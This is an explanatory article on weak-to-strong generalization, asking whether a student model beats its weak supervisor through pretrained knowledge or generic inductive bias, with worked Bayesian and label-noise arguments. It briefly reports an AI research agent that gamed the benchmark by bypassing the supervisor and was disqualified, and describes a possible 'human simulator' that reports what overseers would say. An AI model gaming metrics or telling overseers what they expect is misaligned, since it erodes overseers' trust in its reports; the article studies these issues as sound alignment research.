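# Why a student model can outperform its supervisor: prior knowledge or inductive bias

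## How a student can beat the labels it was trained on

In weak-to-strong generalization, a machine learning model learns a task from the answers of a less capable model, some of them wrong, and becomes more accurate than that model. The model or person that supplies the answers is the supervisor, and the model that learns from them is the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could train AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check, a problem that nobody could yet study directly. In their example, an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, and a human reviewer cannot reliably tell whether the code is safe or does what the user asked, so some of the reviewer's verdicts will be wrong. Burns and colleagues replaced the reviewer with a small language model and the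 assistant with a large one, then examined what the large one learned.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and probes

Developers usually train a language model in two rounds. In the first, called pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to annotate the text, because it already contains the correct next word. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and some less obvious things. For example, the pretraining data of OpenAI's GPT-4 included records of chess games, so the model had already processed a good deal of chess before anyone trained it to solve chess puzzles.

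Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on far fewer examples for one particular job. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the network should give. For instance, a film review might be paired with the label "positive". The training algorithm changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower the loss. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels.

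A linear probe takes less compute than fine-tuning and leaves the network unchanged. The experimenter freezes the weights, records the activations (the numbers the network computes internally for each input), and fits only a logistic regression to them, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. If the probe does well, the activations already held the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Burns and colleagues compared probes with fine-tuning on some of their language tasks, where guessing scores 50%. With true labels, probes averaged 72% and fine-tuning 82%. This suggests that the frozen activations already held much of what the tasks required, though not all of it in a form that a weighted sum could extract.

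### The experiment and its measure

The experiment has three steps.

1. **Make a supervisor.** Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels for one half of a dataset, then collect its answers on the other half. These answers are the weak labels.
2. **Train the student.** Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the second half, with the weak labels as its targets. No true label enters its training.
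3. **Train a ceiling.** Fine-tune the same large pretrained model on true labels instead, to find out how well it can do with good supervision.

The experimenters then give all three models the same test and score their answers against the true ones. Burns and colleagues turned the language tasks into yes-or-no questions, so a weak label for these tasks is a probability such as "70% yes". For chess, a weak label is the single move to which the supervisor gives the highest probability.

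To compare results across tasks they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points and the student has closed 12, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as true ones. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

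PGR doesn't account for how well the student would have done without weak labels, which can matter a great deal. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports this score for a set of open models. The supervisor, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family, averaged 52.6% on five collections of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday social situations. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 86.0% after training on the supervisor's labels and 87.0% after training on true ones, for a PGR of 0.97. But the same student scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning, which would already give a PGR of 0.78. The paper instead measures recovery from the student's score before fine-tuning. On that measure, the weak labels recovered 6.6 of the 7.6 points gained from true labels.

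### What Burns and colleagues found

The models in the 2023 experiments came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every pairing, by a margin that depended heavily on the task.

On 22 standard language tasks, covering things like ethics, common sense and sentiment, the PGR stayed above 0.2 even where a very small model supervised a very large one. It rose with the size of the student, and for the largest students it was often above 0.5. (An additional loss term that favours confident answers took it to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap.)

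On chess puzzles, by contrast, larger students recovered less of the performance gap for any given supervisor. The PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. Some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning, which means that the weak labels had damaged an ability the models already had.

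Results were poorest on reward modelling, the task closest to the experiment's purpose. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot. On this task, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Researchers have since raised PGR on particular datasets. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one such effort, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but made no significant difference when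 Anthropic tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. One agent working on the mathematics data noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and from then on ignored the supervisor. Anthropic disqualified that entry, but it is still a useful warning that a high PGR can come from almost any source of extra accuracy, including ones unrelated to learning from weak labels.

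### Why copying should win

It is odd that students beat their supervisors at all. Take a yes-or-no question to which the supervisor gives probability $q$ of "yes", and let $p$ be the student's probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and for any fixed $q$ it is smallest when $p = q$. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula. Say the supervisor puts 0.7 on "yes" and the answer is really "no". A student that copies the 0.7 has a loss of 0.61 on this question (with natural logarithms). A student that rightly puts only 0.1 on "yes" has a loss of 1.64. Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so on this question it pushes the better student towards the mistake.

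Over a whole dataset, too, the student with the lowest possible loss is an exact copy of the supervisor, errors included, and its PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning on weak labels should end in perfect imitation if data is unlimited. The student is the larger model, so we can't assume it lacks the capacity to copy the supervisor.

In the earlier example, the student scores 72% and its supervisor 60%. On 100 test questions, the student must therefore correct at least 12 of the supervisor's 40 errors. If it also gets five questions wrong that the supervisor got right, it must correct 17. Apart from any doubt the supervisor shows, nothing in the weak labels distinguishes the 40 errors from the 60 correct answers, so something other than the labels must steer the student's disagreements towards the errors.

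In practice, students do copy some of their supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. The rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the errors. Larger students repeated fewer of them, although they would be expected to repeat more if copying depended only on capacity.

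The student also copies more of its supervisor's errors as training goes on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires true labels. Too many labels can also erode the student's advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding supervisor-labelled examples beyond a certain number drove that advantage towards zero, even though a wide gap in capacity remained. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the student fitting its supervisor incompletely, and an explanation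 of the effect has to account for why what the student fits first, or most easily, is mostly correct.

### Two routes past a supervisor that pose no puzzle

A student can also outperform its supervisor by searching at test time, for example by looking more moves ahead in a game or trying more ways to solve a problem before answering. It can also train on outcomes that can be checked without the supervisor, such as a won game or a program that passes its tests. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which outplayed Samuel in the 1950s, learned through self-play, and current language models get much of their skill in mathematics and coding from reinforcement learning on such outcomes. Search improves the student's answers through extra computation, while checkable outcomes provide a more reliable training signal than the supervisor. A student that only fits weak labels and answers without searching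 has neither advantage.

### Two explanations

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student already knew how to do the task. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels then only have to indicate which of the many things the model can compute is wanted, and they can do that even with a fair number of mistakes. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes this as eliciting the model's "latent knowledge" rather than teaching it a new task from scratch.

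One of the probe results fits this account. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a model on weak labels, froze it, and then fitted a probe with true labels. The probe reached 78%, against 72% for a probe on the original model, so training on flawed answers had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a counterpart for small networks. Their student starts with the rough region where the relevant feature lies, as if from pretraining, and the weak labels are enough for it to find the exact direction. The proof assumes the pretrained knowledge, so it shows that elicitation can work, but not how much it contributes to the effect in real language models.

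The rival explanation, inductive bias, does not require prior knowledge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove that a student can outperform its supervisor simply by being bigger. Their result covers networks with a random first layer and no pretraining, and it requires stopping training early enough. Such a student has no prior knowledge for the labels to elicit, but its architecture and the way it learns lead it to fit the target function sooner than it fits the supervisor's errors.

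Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, accept that result for simple models but argue that language models do need pretraining. They took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another, saved during pretraining, and trained a student from each on a smaller supervisor model's labels. The tasks were to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest snapshots failed to beat the supervisor. Students from later snapshots did beat it, but their performance eventually levelled off as pretraining continued.

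This is good evidence that a language-model student needs decent features before it can outperform its supervisor. It is weaker evidence that the student relies on stored knowledge of the answers, since a barely pretrained network learns poorly from any labels. In Yao and colleagues' accompanying mathematical model, a student without pretraining fails even when trained on true labels, because they chose a target too hard to learn from a random start.

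Medvedev and colleagues also treat pretraining as one way a student might acquire a better inductive bias, rather than as a competing explanation. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the labels equally well. In their example, a Chinese speaker learns to pronounce the names of Chinese colleagues from someone who speaks no Chinese. The student ends up pronouncing the names better than the teacher, and one could attribute this to knowing Chinese or to a bias towards the sounds that Chinese allows.

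## What "knowledge" and "inductive bias" mean, and whether they differ

Whether the Chinese-speaking student has knowledge or only a bias depends on what the two words mean, and the usual definitions overlap.

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one function rather than another that fits the labels equally well. A function here is a rule that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that no training example covers. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, and then broaden it. A network "prefers" a function only in the sense that training produces it more often than the alternatives.

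Some biases exclude functions. For example, a learner that can only draw straight lines can't fit a curve. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls these restriction biases and contrasts them with soft biases, which favor some functions over others without excluding any. Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to a high power of $x$ and a penalty that grows with the power. The fit uses higher terms when the data follow a curve, but it is a line when the data lie on one, because higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The biases that matter for weak-to-strong generalization are probably mostly soft, since a large student usually has the capacity to represent its supervisor's errors.

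Generic bias is the part of inductive bias that a network has before any training, from its architecture, starting weights and training rule. Latent knowledge is information about a task that a model acquired before training on the weak labels and that its outputs do not reveal by default. Elicitation means getting the model to use that information. The same feature of a model can be both bias and knowledge, because "bias" refers to its effect on which function the model learns and "knowledge" refers to its origin in earlier training.

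### Why any gain needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show that a learner without a bias cannot generalize. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each way of labelling the eight kinds as tasty or not is a possible rule, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. After a learner has tasted six kinds, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the learner guesses about those two, both guesses are right under one rule, one is right under two rules, and neither is right under the fourth, so its average score on them is 50%.

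The same reasoning applies if we replace the tasting with weak labels from a supervisor who labels the six kinds correctly 70% of the time.

1. The learner starts with no preference, so all 256 rules are equally likely.
2. The supervisor's errors are independent. Each label has a 70% chance of being right, whatever the other labels are.
3. The label on one kind of bowl is then no evidence about any other kind, because the rules that agree on the first kind split evenly on the second.
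4. The only evidence about a labelled kind is therefore its own label, and the learner's best guess is to repeat it. On the two unlabelled kinds it can only toss a coin.

This learner copies its supervisor where it has labels and guesses where it has none, so its expected accuracy can't exceed 70%. To overrule a label it would need evidence from other bowls, and such evidence exists only if some rules are likelier than others. If temperature alone probably decides the matter, for instance, three hot bowls with the label "tasty" count against a fourth with the label "not tasty". (A learner could also do better if the supervisor labelled the same bowl many times with fresh errors, but a supervisor model normally gives the same input the same label.)

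David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because giving every rule the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, however many examples one has. They accept the weaker claim that any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner would do well. The weaker claim still implies that a student that beats its supervisor must have a bias that suits the task.

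Real tasks are very different from random ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most about one random string in a thousand can be output by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string, but the labels of ordinary datasets compress a great deal.

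Neural networks show the same tendency even before training. Goldblum and colleagues used language models with GPT-2's architecture and random weights to generate ten-symbol sequences from two tokens. The models produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones. Pretrained GPT-2 models had an even stronger bias towards simple sequences.

### How strong the bias has to be

Bayes' rule expresses the argument as a formula. For a function $f$ and a set $S$ of labelled examples,

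$$P(f \mid S) \propto P(f)\,P(S \mid f)$$

The prior, $P(f)$, is the probability of $f$ before seeing the labels. The likelihood, $P(S \mid f)$, is the probability of getting those labels if $f$ is the true rule. Their product, normalized, is the posterior, the probability of $f$ given the labels. In this formula the inductive bias is the prior. If the prior is the same for every function, the posterior depends only on the likelihood and is highest for a function that reproduces every label.

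A neural network contains no explicit prior, but *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) defines one as $P(f)$, how often an untrained network computes the function $f$ when its weights are drawn at random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied functions of seven binary variables, which have 128 possible inputs, training networks on 64 of these and testing them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

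To check that the preference for simple functions was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. The weakened networks did significantly worse on simple targets, and both versions did poorly on very complex ones. The weakened networks still gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but that wasn't enough to offset the number of more complex functions, which doubles with every extra bit of complexity.

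Those experiments used correct labels and assigned zero likelihood to any function that got even one label wrong. With labels from a weak supervisor, this would eliminate the true rule at the supervisor's first mistake. To outperform its supervisor, a student must also be able to disagree with some of its training labels, which in practice is often achieved by stopping training early.

Suppose a supervisor gets 30 of 100 labels wrong, and the student's likelihood allows for errors at that rate. The true rule disagrees with 30 labels, and an exact copy of the supervisor disagrees with none. Each disagreement multiplies the likelihood by 0.3/0.7, so the copy's likelihood is higher by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)^{30}$, or about $2^{37}$. The true rule has the higher posterior probability only if the prior favours it by more than about 37 bits.

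If the errors fall at random, the copy amounts to the true rule plus a list of 30 exceptions, and there are about $2^{85}$ such lists. Unless the prior gives these lists more total weight than the plain rule, a typical copy starts at least 85 bits behind, and the true rule easily ends up more probable. But if the supervisor's errors follow a rule of their own, such as calling every sarcastic review positive, adding that rule might take only 10 bits. The copy would then end up more probable, so a preference for simplicity would preserve these errors even though it removes scattered ones.

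### The objection that knowledge is a learned bias

Pretraining fits into Bayes' rule without difficulty. Let $D$ be the pretraining data, and assume that $D$ has no bearing on the weak labels except through the true rule. Then

$$P(f \mid D, S) \propto P(f \mid D)\,P(S \mid f)$$

Fine-tuning now starts from $P(f \mid D)$ instead of $P(f)$. This new prior combines what the model learned about the task with the bias of its architecture, so the two sides of the debate may be giving the same explanation of weak-to-strong generalization, that the student's prior favours the truth over the supervisor's errors. Knowledge would then be a bias that came from data.

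The mathematics of generalization supports the objection. Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues both rely on a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a learner with $n$ examples:

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R(f)$ is the error rate on the examples and $R(f)$ the expected error rate on new ones. The bound holds for any prior that someone fixes before drawing the examples, wherever it came from. (With weak labels, "error" means disagreement with the supervisor, so the bound alone doesn't promise that the student will do better.)

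Design and data can also produce the same preference. The designers of convolutional networks, a standard architecture for images, built in the constraint that shifting a picture should shift the network's response correspondingly. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no such built-in constraint, yet Wilson notes that vision transformers can satisfy it more closely after training than convolutional networks do. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) adds that the biases of machine learning models are products of human experience and scientific knowledge. On that view, even a generic bias is knowledge that first belonged to the designers.

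For one model on one task, the objection seems right. Two students with the same prior and the same likelihood reach the same posterior, whatever their histories. But the history matters when the task changes, because the two kinds of bias then behave differently. A generic bias comes with the architecture and is present on every task, while a learned bias exists only for what pretraining covered. If the pretraining data contained no Chinese, a language model should lose its advantage with Chinese names but keep whatever its architecture contributes.

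A generic inductive bias can help even on data a network wasn't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on things like airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. The arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures didn't help. It still generalized well, mostly because of its bias toward simple solutions. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, worry that their students relied on knowledge that future models may lack. The students' pretraining data already included human-level work on the tasks, but there may be no comparable record of superhuman work for future models to learn from.

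This reply needs two qualifications. A generic bias is present on every task but doesn't always help, and it didn't on Mingard and colleagues' complex targets. Pretraining can also affect tasks well beyond the topics it covered. Pretrained GPT-2 has an extra preference for simple sequences, which isn't knowledge of any topic, and someone who speaks Mandarin probably has a head start with Cantonese names too.

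### Three grades of prior help

The student's own contribution to learning from weak labels can be more or less specific. The student may already have the answer stored, so that the labels only have to indicate which stored answer is wanted. The answer may instead be new to the student, but its internal features make the right rule easy to state. Or the student may have only a generic preference for simplicity.

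All three could help someone learn a Chinese colleague's name from a teacher who speaks no Chinese. Suppose the name is Xu, which sounds a little like "shoe", but the teacher pronounces it "zoo".

A student who has known people called Xu since childhood already has the correct pronunciation stored. The student needs the teacher's attempt only to tell which name is meant, and then says it correctly.

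A student with a good representation is like someone who speaks Mandarin, and so knows its sounds, but has never come across this name. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, ignoring tone, and "zoo" as the teacher says it may not be one of them. The student chooses a nearby syllable that does exist, which may be the right one.

Suppose the student also speaks no Chinese and has only a generic preference, such as assuming that a name has one pronunciation. If the teacher usually says "shoe" but sometimes says "zoo", the student will settle on "shoe" and become more reliable than the teacher. If the teacher always says "zoo", the student will learn to say "zoo" too.

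In ordinary speech, the first two grades would count as knowing Chinese. Medvedev and colleagues' phrase "better inductive bias" fits the second and third, but it is a strained description of remembering a name. So the dispute over words is mainly about the second grade, where the student has information about Chinese and uses it to narrow down the possible answers. Changing the language separates the grades more usefully than a definition does. If the new colleague is Hungarian and the student speaks only Chinese, the student has little left to use besides the generic preference.

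The theoretical papers that Yao and colleagues survey differ in much the same way. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the target is a weighted mixture of concepts already present in the pretrained model, which is close to a stored answer. Charikar and colleagues assume that a small trainable layer on top of fixed pretrained features can express the true function, which is an assumption about representation. A few others, including Medvedev and colleagues, don't use pretraining and rely on the student's size and training procedure.

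### How many labels each grade needs

Selecting something the student already has takes far fewer labels than learning it. Suppose again that 30% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, independently of one another. A perfectly reliable label carries at most 1 bit of information. At this error rate it carries at most

$$1 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.119 \text{ bits}$$

A student that already has 1,000 equally likely concepts needs $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, to identify the right one. That takes at least about 84 labels, and somewhat more in practice. If any two of the concepts disagree on half the inputs, about 230 labels are enough to pick the right one at least 95% of the time. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of concepts, so a million concepts would raise the minimum only to about 168.

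Now suppose the student must learn a new linear rule over 10,000 features. Such a rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The weights define a direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions. If the inputs are spread evenly around that space, a rule at an angle $\theta$ to the true one gives the wrong answer on a fraction $\theta/180°$ of them. Finding a direction that close takes roughly

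$$10{,}000 \times \log_2\frac{1}{\sin\theta} \text{ bits}$$

Merely to match the supervisor's 70% accuracy, the student has to come within 54° of the true direction. That takes about 3,100 bits, or at least 26,000 labels. A simple method, averaging the inputs after reversing the sign of those with the label "no", needs about 52,000. Higher accuracy costs more, unless pretraining has already reduced the problem to a few relevant features:

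| What the student still has to learn | Information needed | Minimum number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 known concepts applies | 10 bits | 84 |
| A linear rule over 50 known features, to 80% accuracy | 38 bits | 320 |
| A linear rule over 10,000 features, to 80% accuracy | 7,700 bits | 65,000 |

The last row assumes that every direction is equally likely, so it describes a learner with hardly any bias beyond linearity. A generic bias toward simple rules can greatly reduce the number of labels needed if the target is simple. If the rule depends on just ten of the 10,000 features, identifying them takes 111 bits, or at least 940 labels. A student that succeeds with a thousand labels might therefore have useful pretrained features, or it might be untrained but biased toward rules that use few features. Success with a hundred labels would be harder to explain without pretraining,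 unless the target were even simpler.

### Tests that separate the accounts

The two accounts make different predictions when an experimenter changes the student's history or its labels.

1. Remove the pretraining. Train the same architecture from random weights on the same weak labels. If generic bias produces the gain, some of it should survive, whereas a gain from knowledge should disappear. The test is informative only if the untrained network can learn the task from true labels. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical model it can't, so its failure with weak labels doesn't show which account is right. A narrower version removes only the material relevant to the task from the pretraining data, which keeps the rest of the model's abilities largely intact.

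2. Remove the labels. Ask the model to do the task before any fine-tuning, or search its activations for the answer without using labels. A student with only a generic bias has nothing to go on and should score at chance. A high score is good evidence of knowledge, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues' student, at 79.4% before fine-tuning, is an example. A low score proves less, because latent knowledge is by definition something that a model's outputs may not reveal.

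3. Scramble the labels. Shuffle them among the inputs, so that they still show what form an answer takes but no longer carry information about which answer is right. A student that only needed to find out what kind of answer was wanted should lose little, at least with a few examples or brief training. (Long training on shuffled labels would teach any student to ignore the input.) A student that gets its information about the task from the labels should fall to chance.

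4. Count the labels. Find out how accuracy rises as the number of weak labels grows. A jump within the first hundred or so suggests selection among things the student already had, and a slow climb over tens of thousands suggests that it is learning the rule from the labels. As the example with ten relevant features shows, the result needs a comparison with an untrained learner on the same target.

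5. Change the pattern of the errors. Keep the supervisor's error rate the same, but scatter the errors at random in one version and have them follow a simple rule in the other. A generic preference for simplicity should correct the scattered errors and copy the rule. Knowledge of the task could in principle correct both, provided the student's own answer has a stronger hold than the supervisor's rule. In initial experiments of this kind, Burns and colleagues found that students gained more when the errors were harder to imitate. But knowledge can also work against the student here. A model that has read a great deal by and about people may have a good representation of what a human supervisor would say, and that representation fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. The result would be a human simulator, a model that reports what its supervisor would say instead of what it has itself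 computed to be true. More labels would only make that outcome more likely.

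## Errors without a pattern, which a student averages out

Inductive bias most easily corrects a supervisor's errors when they are unrelated to the input. If nothing about a question indicates whether its label is wrong, a student can reproduce the errors only by memorising them one at a time. A student that can't do this, perhaps because it is too small or trains too briefly, learns the pattern the labels share, which is mostly correct.

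### A majority vote among similar inputs

Suppose every yes-or-no label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the input and whatever the other labels, and that $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Let $\eta(x)$ be 1 if the true answer to question $x$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Then

$$P(\text{label is "yes"} \mid x) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\eta(x)$$

This is $1-\varepsilon$ when the truth is "yes" and $\varepsilon$ when it is "no", so it is above one half exactly when the true answer is "yes".

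Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probability matches the frequency of the labels. A student that must give the same probability to every question in a group of similar questions therefore learns the fraction of the group's labels that are "yes". With 30% of labels wrong, that fraction is near 0.7 for a group whose true answer is "yes" and near 0.3 for a group whose true answer is "no". Test accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher probability, so the student gets both groups right.

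In a small group the average can end up on the wrong side by chance. For an odd number $n$ of labels, the probability that most are right is

$$\sum_{k>n/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^k\,\varepsilon^{\,n-k}$$

Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *When the crowd gets it wrong*, trace this formula to Nicolas de Condorcet, who used it in 1785 to argue that a large jury decides better than a single juror. It gives these results:

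| Labels in the group | Majority right if 70% of labels are right | Majority right if 55% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% |
| 11 | 92% | 63% |
| 21 | 97% | 68% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the questions in a group share a true answer, and the student's bias determines which questions it groups together. The oatmeal taster with no preference among rules treats each kind of bowl as its own group, so it never gets past 70%. A taster with a bias that grouped hot bowls with cold ones would do no better if temperature decides the taste.

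With more than two possible answers, a student can learn the right one even when most labels are wrong, as long as the right answer is still the most common label. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that with $K$ classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a network can approach the best possible accuracy if fewer than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels are wrong. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong. The theorem holds as data grows without limit, for networks whose estimated label probabilities converge on the true ones.

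Burns and colleagues' warning that unlimited data should produce perfect imitation concerns errors that follow a rule, so it is consistent with a student averaging out random ones. A supervisor model normally gives the same question the same answer, so its errors follow from the input by some rule, which a student could learn with enough labels. If the rule is too hard to find with limited data, the errors are as good as random to the student.

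### Networks that learned from mostly wrong labels

Researchers knew before the 2023 experiments that networks without pretraining could learn despite random label errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on correctly labeled images mixed with many more labeled at random. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every correct one, so about 11 labels in every 101 were right, compared with 10.1 from pure guessing. A convolutional network still identified 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

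Rolnick and colleagues argue that the random labels in a batch push the weights in conflicting directions and roughly cancel, while the correct labels all push the same way. In the limit of very large batches, noise weakens the training signal but doesn't change its direction. When they simulated that limit, accuracy no longer fell as they added noise.

A student needs more data to average out more random errors. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, or about 22,000 labels in all. With fifty random labels for each correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in all.

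Most of these experiments reused the same image with many different labels, so the network could have averaged the labels of each image. A control experiment in which the random labels went to other images gave essentially the same accuracy, so the networks must have been pooling labels across different pictures of the same digit.

The errors didn't have to be uniform either. In one experiment the wrong labels favoured particular digits, such as those that networks most often confuse with the right one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. However, Rolnick and colleagues let the errors depend only on the correct digit. A badly written 7 was no more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one, whereas people make more mistakes on badly written digits.

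### The same accuracy with different errors

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters for pretrained students. They began with linear probes on a set of science questions, using activations from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. The supervisor probe used only some of the activations, for example the first 300. The student probe could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones.

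- **Errors the student can reproduce.** Trained on the smaller probe's answers, the student repeated many of its errors and hardly improved on it.
- **Random errors.** Burns and colleagues then took the true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the accuracy of each smaller probe. The student now became much more accurate than its labels.
- **A mixture.** Finally, they added random flips to the answers of the 300-activation probe. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this probe had before the flips, and so removed the added noise but kept the probe's own mistakes.

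The student's features and the information in them about the right answers were the same in all three cases, and only the errors differed.

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned full models on six equally accurate sets of labels for each of three language datasets. One set contained a real supervisor's answers. They made the other five by flipping true labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident, or on the questions it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied greatly between the sets.

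The kind of error also affected how training progressed. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training without learning the errors. With a real supervisor's answers, it often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the errors were on the longest questions, the student learned them much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect.

The last experiment made imitation trivial. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating the weak label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 ± 0.003. Their loss term for confident answers, which had been very effective on the original tasks, now gave an average PGR of only 0.046, though it still helped noticeably on a few tasks.

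This counts against a simple version of the knowledge account. The extra sentence removed nothing the student had learned in pretraining, yet nearly all of the gain disappeared, so knowing the answers was not enough. The student's own answer also had to be easier to produce than the supervisor's, and reading a label off the prompt is easier than almost anything else. A pretrained student's success with random errors doesn't count against the knowledge account, because we would expect it under either account.

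### Why larger students repeat fewer mistakes

In the GPT-4 family, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor fell as student size increased, on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. A shortage of capacity can't explain this, because larger students have more capacity, and neither can early stopping, because they did not use it.

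On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with the supervisor's wrong answer is right, so repeating fewer of the supervisor's mistakes means getting more of those questions right. It is still unclear why a larger student would do better on questions the supervisor labeled incorrectly.

One possible explanation is the student's prior knowledge. A larger pretrained model can already do more of the tasks, and fine-tuning may bring out its own answers more easily than it teaches the supervisor's mistakes. Alternatively, a small model's mistakes may come from quirks of its own features. A larger model with different features would have no simple way to express those mistakes and would treat them much like noise. Burns and colleagues mention earlier work on distillation (training one network on another's outputs) in which students had surprising difficulty matching the other network's predictions,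 even when they had the capacity to do so.

Size can also help without pretraining. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a perceptron (a single-layer network) got about 40% of MNIST digits right, while the convolutional network got 91%. But the two also differ in architecture, so size may not explain the whole gap.

In the GPT-4 family, size and pretraining compute increased together, so we can't tell which of them made agreement fall. Yao and colleagues' snapshots of a single model, which differ in pretraining but not in size, suggest that pretraining accounts for at least some of the trend. A cleaner test would be to train networks of several sizes from scratch on one supervisor's answers and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes each one repeats.

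### Chess models that outplay their training games

Chess offers an example with real human errors and no pretraining. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on game records from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and results, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500.

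The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player in their training data. The third did not exceed the highest player rating in its own training data.

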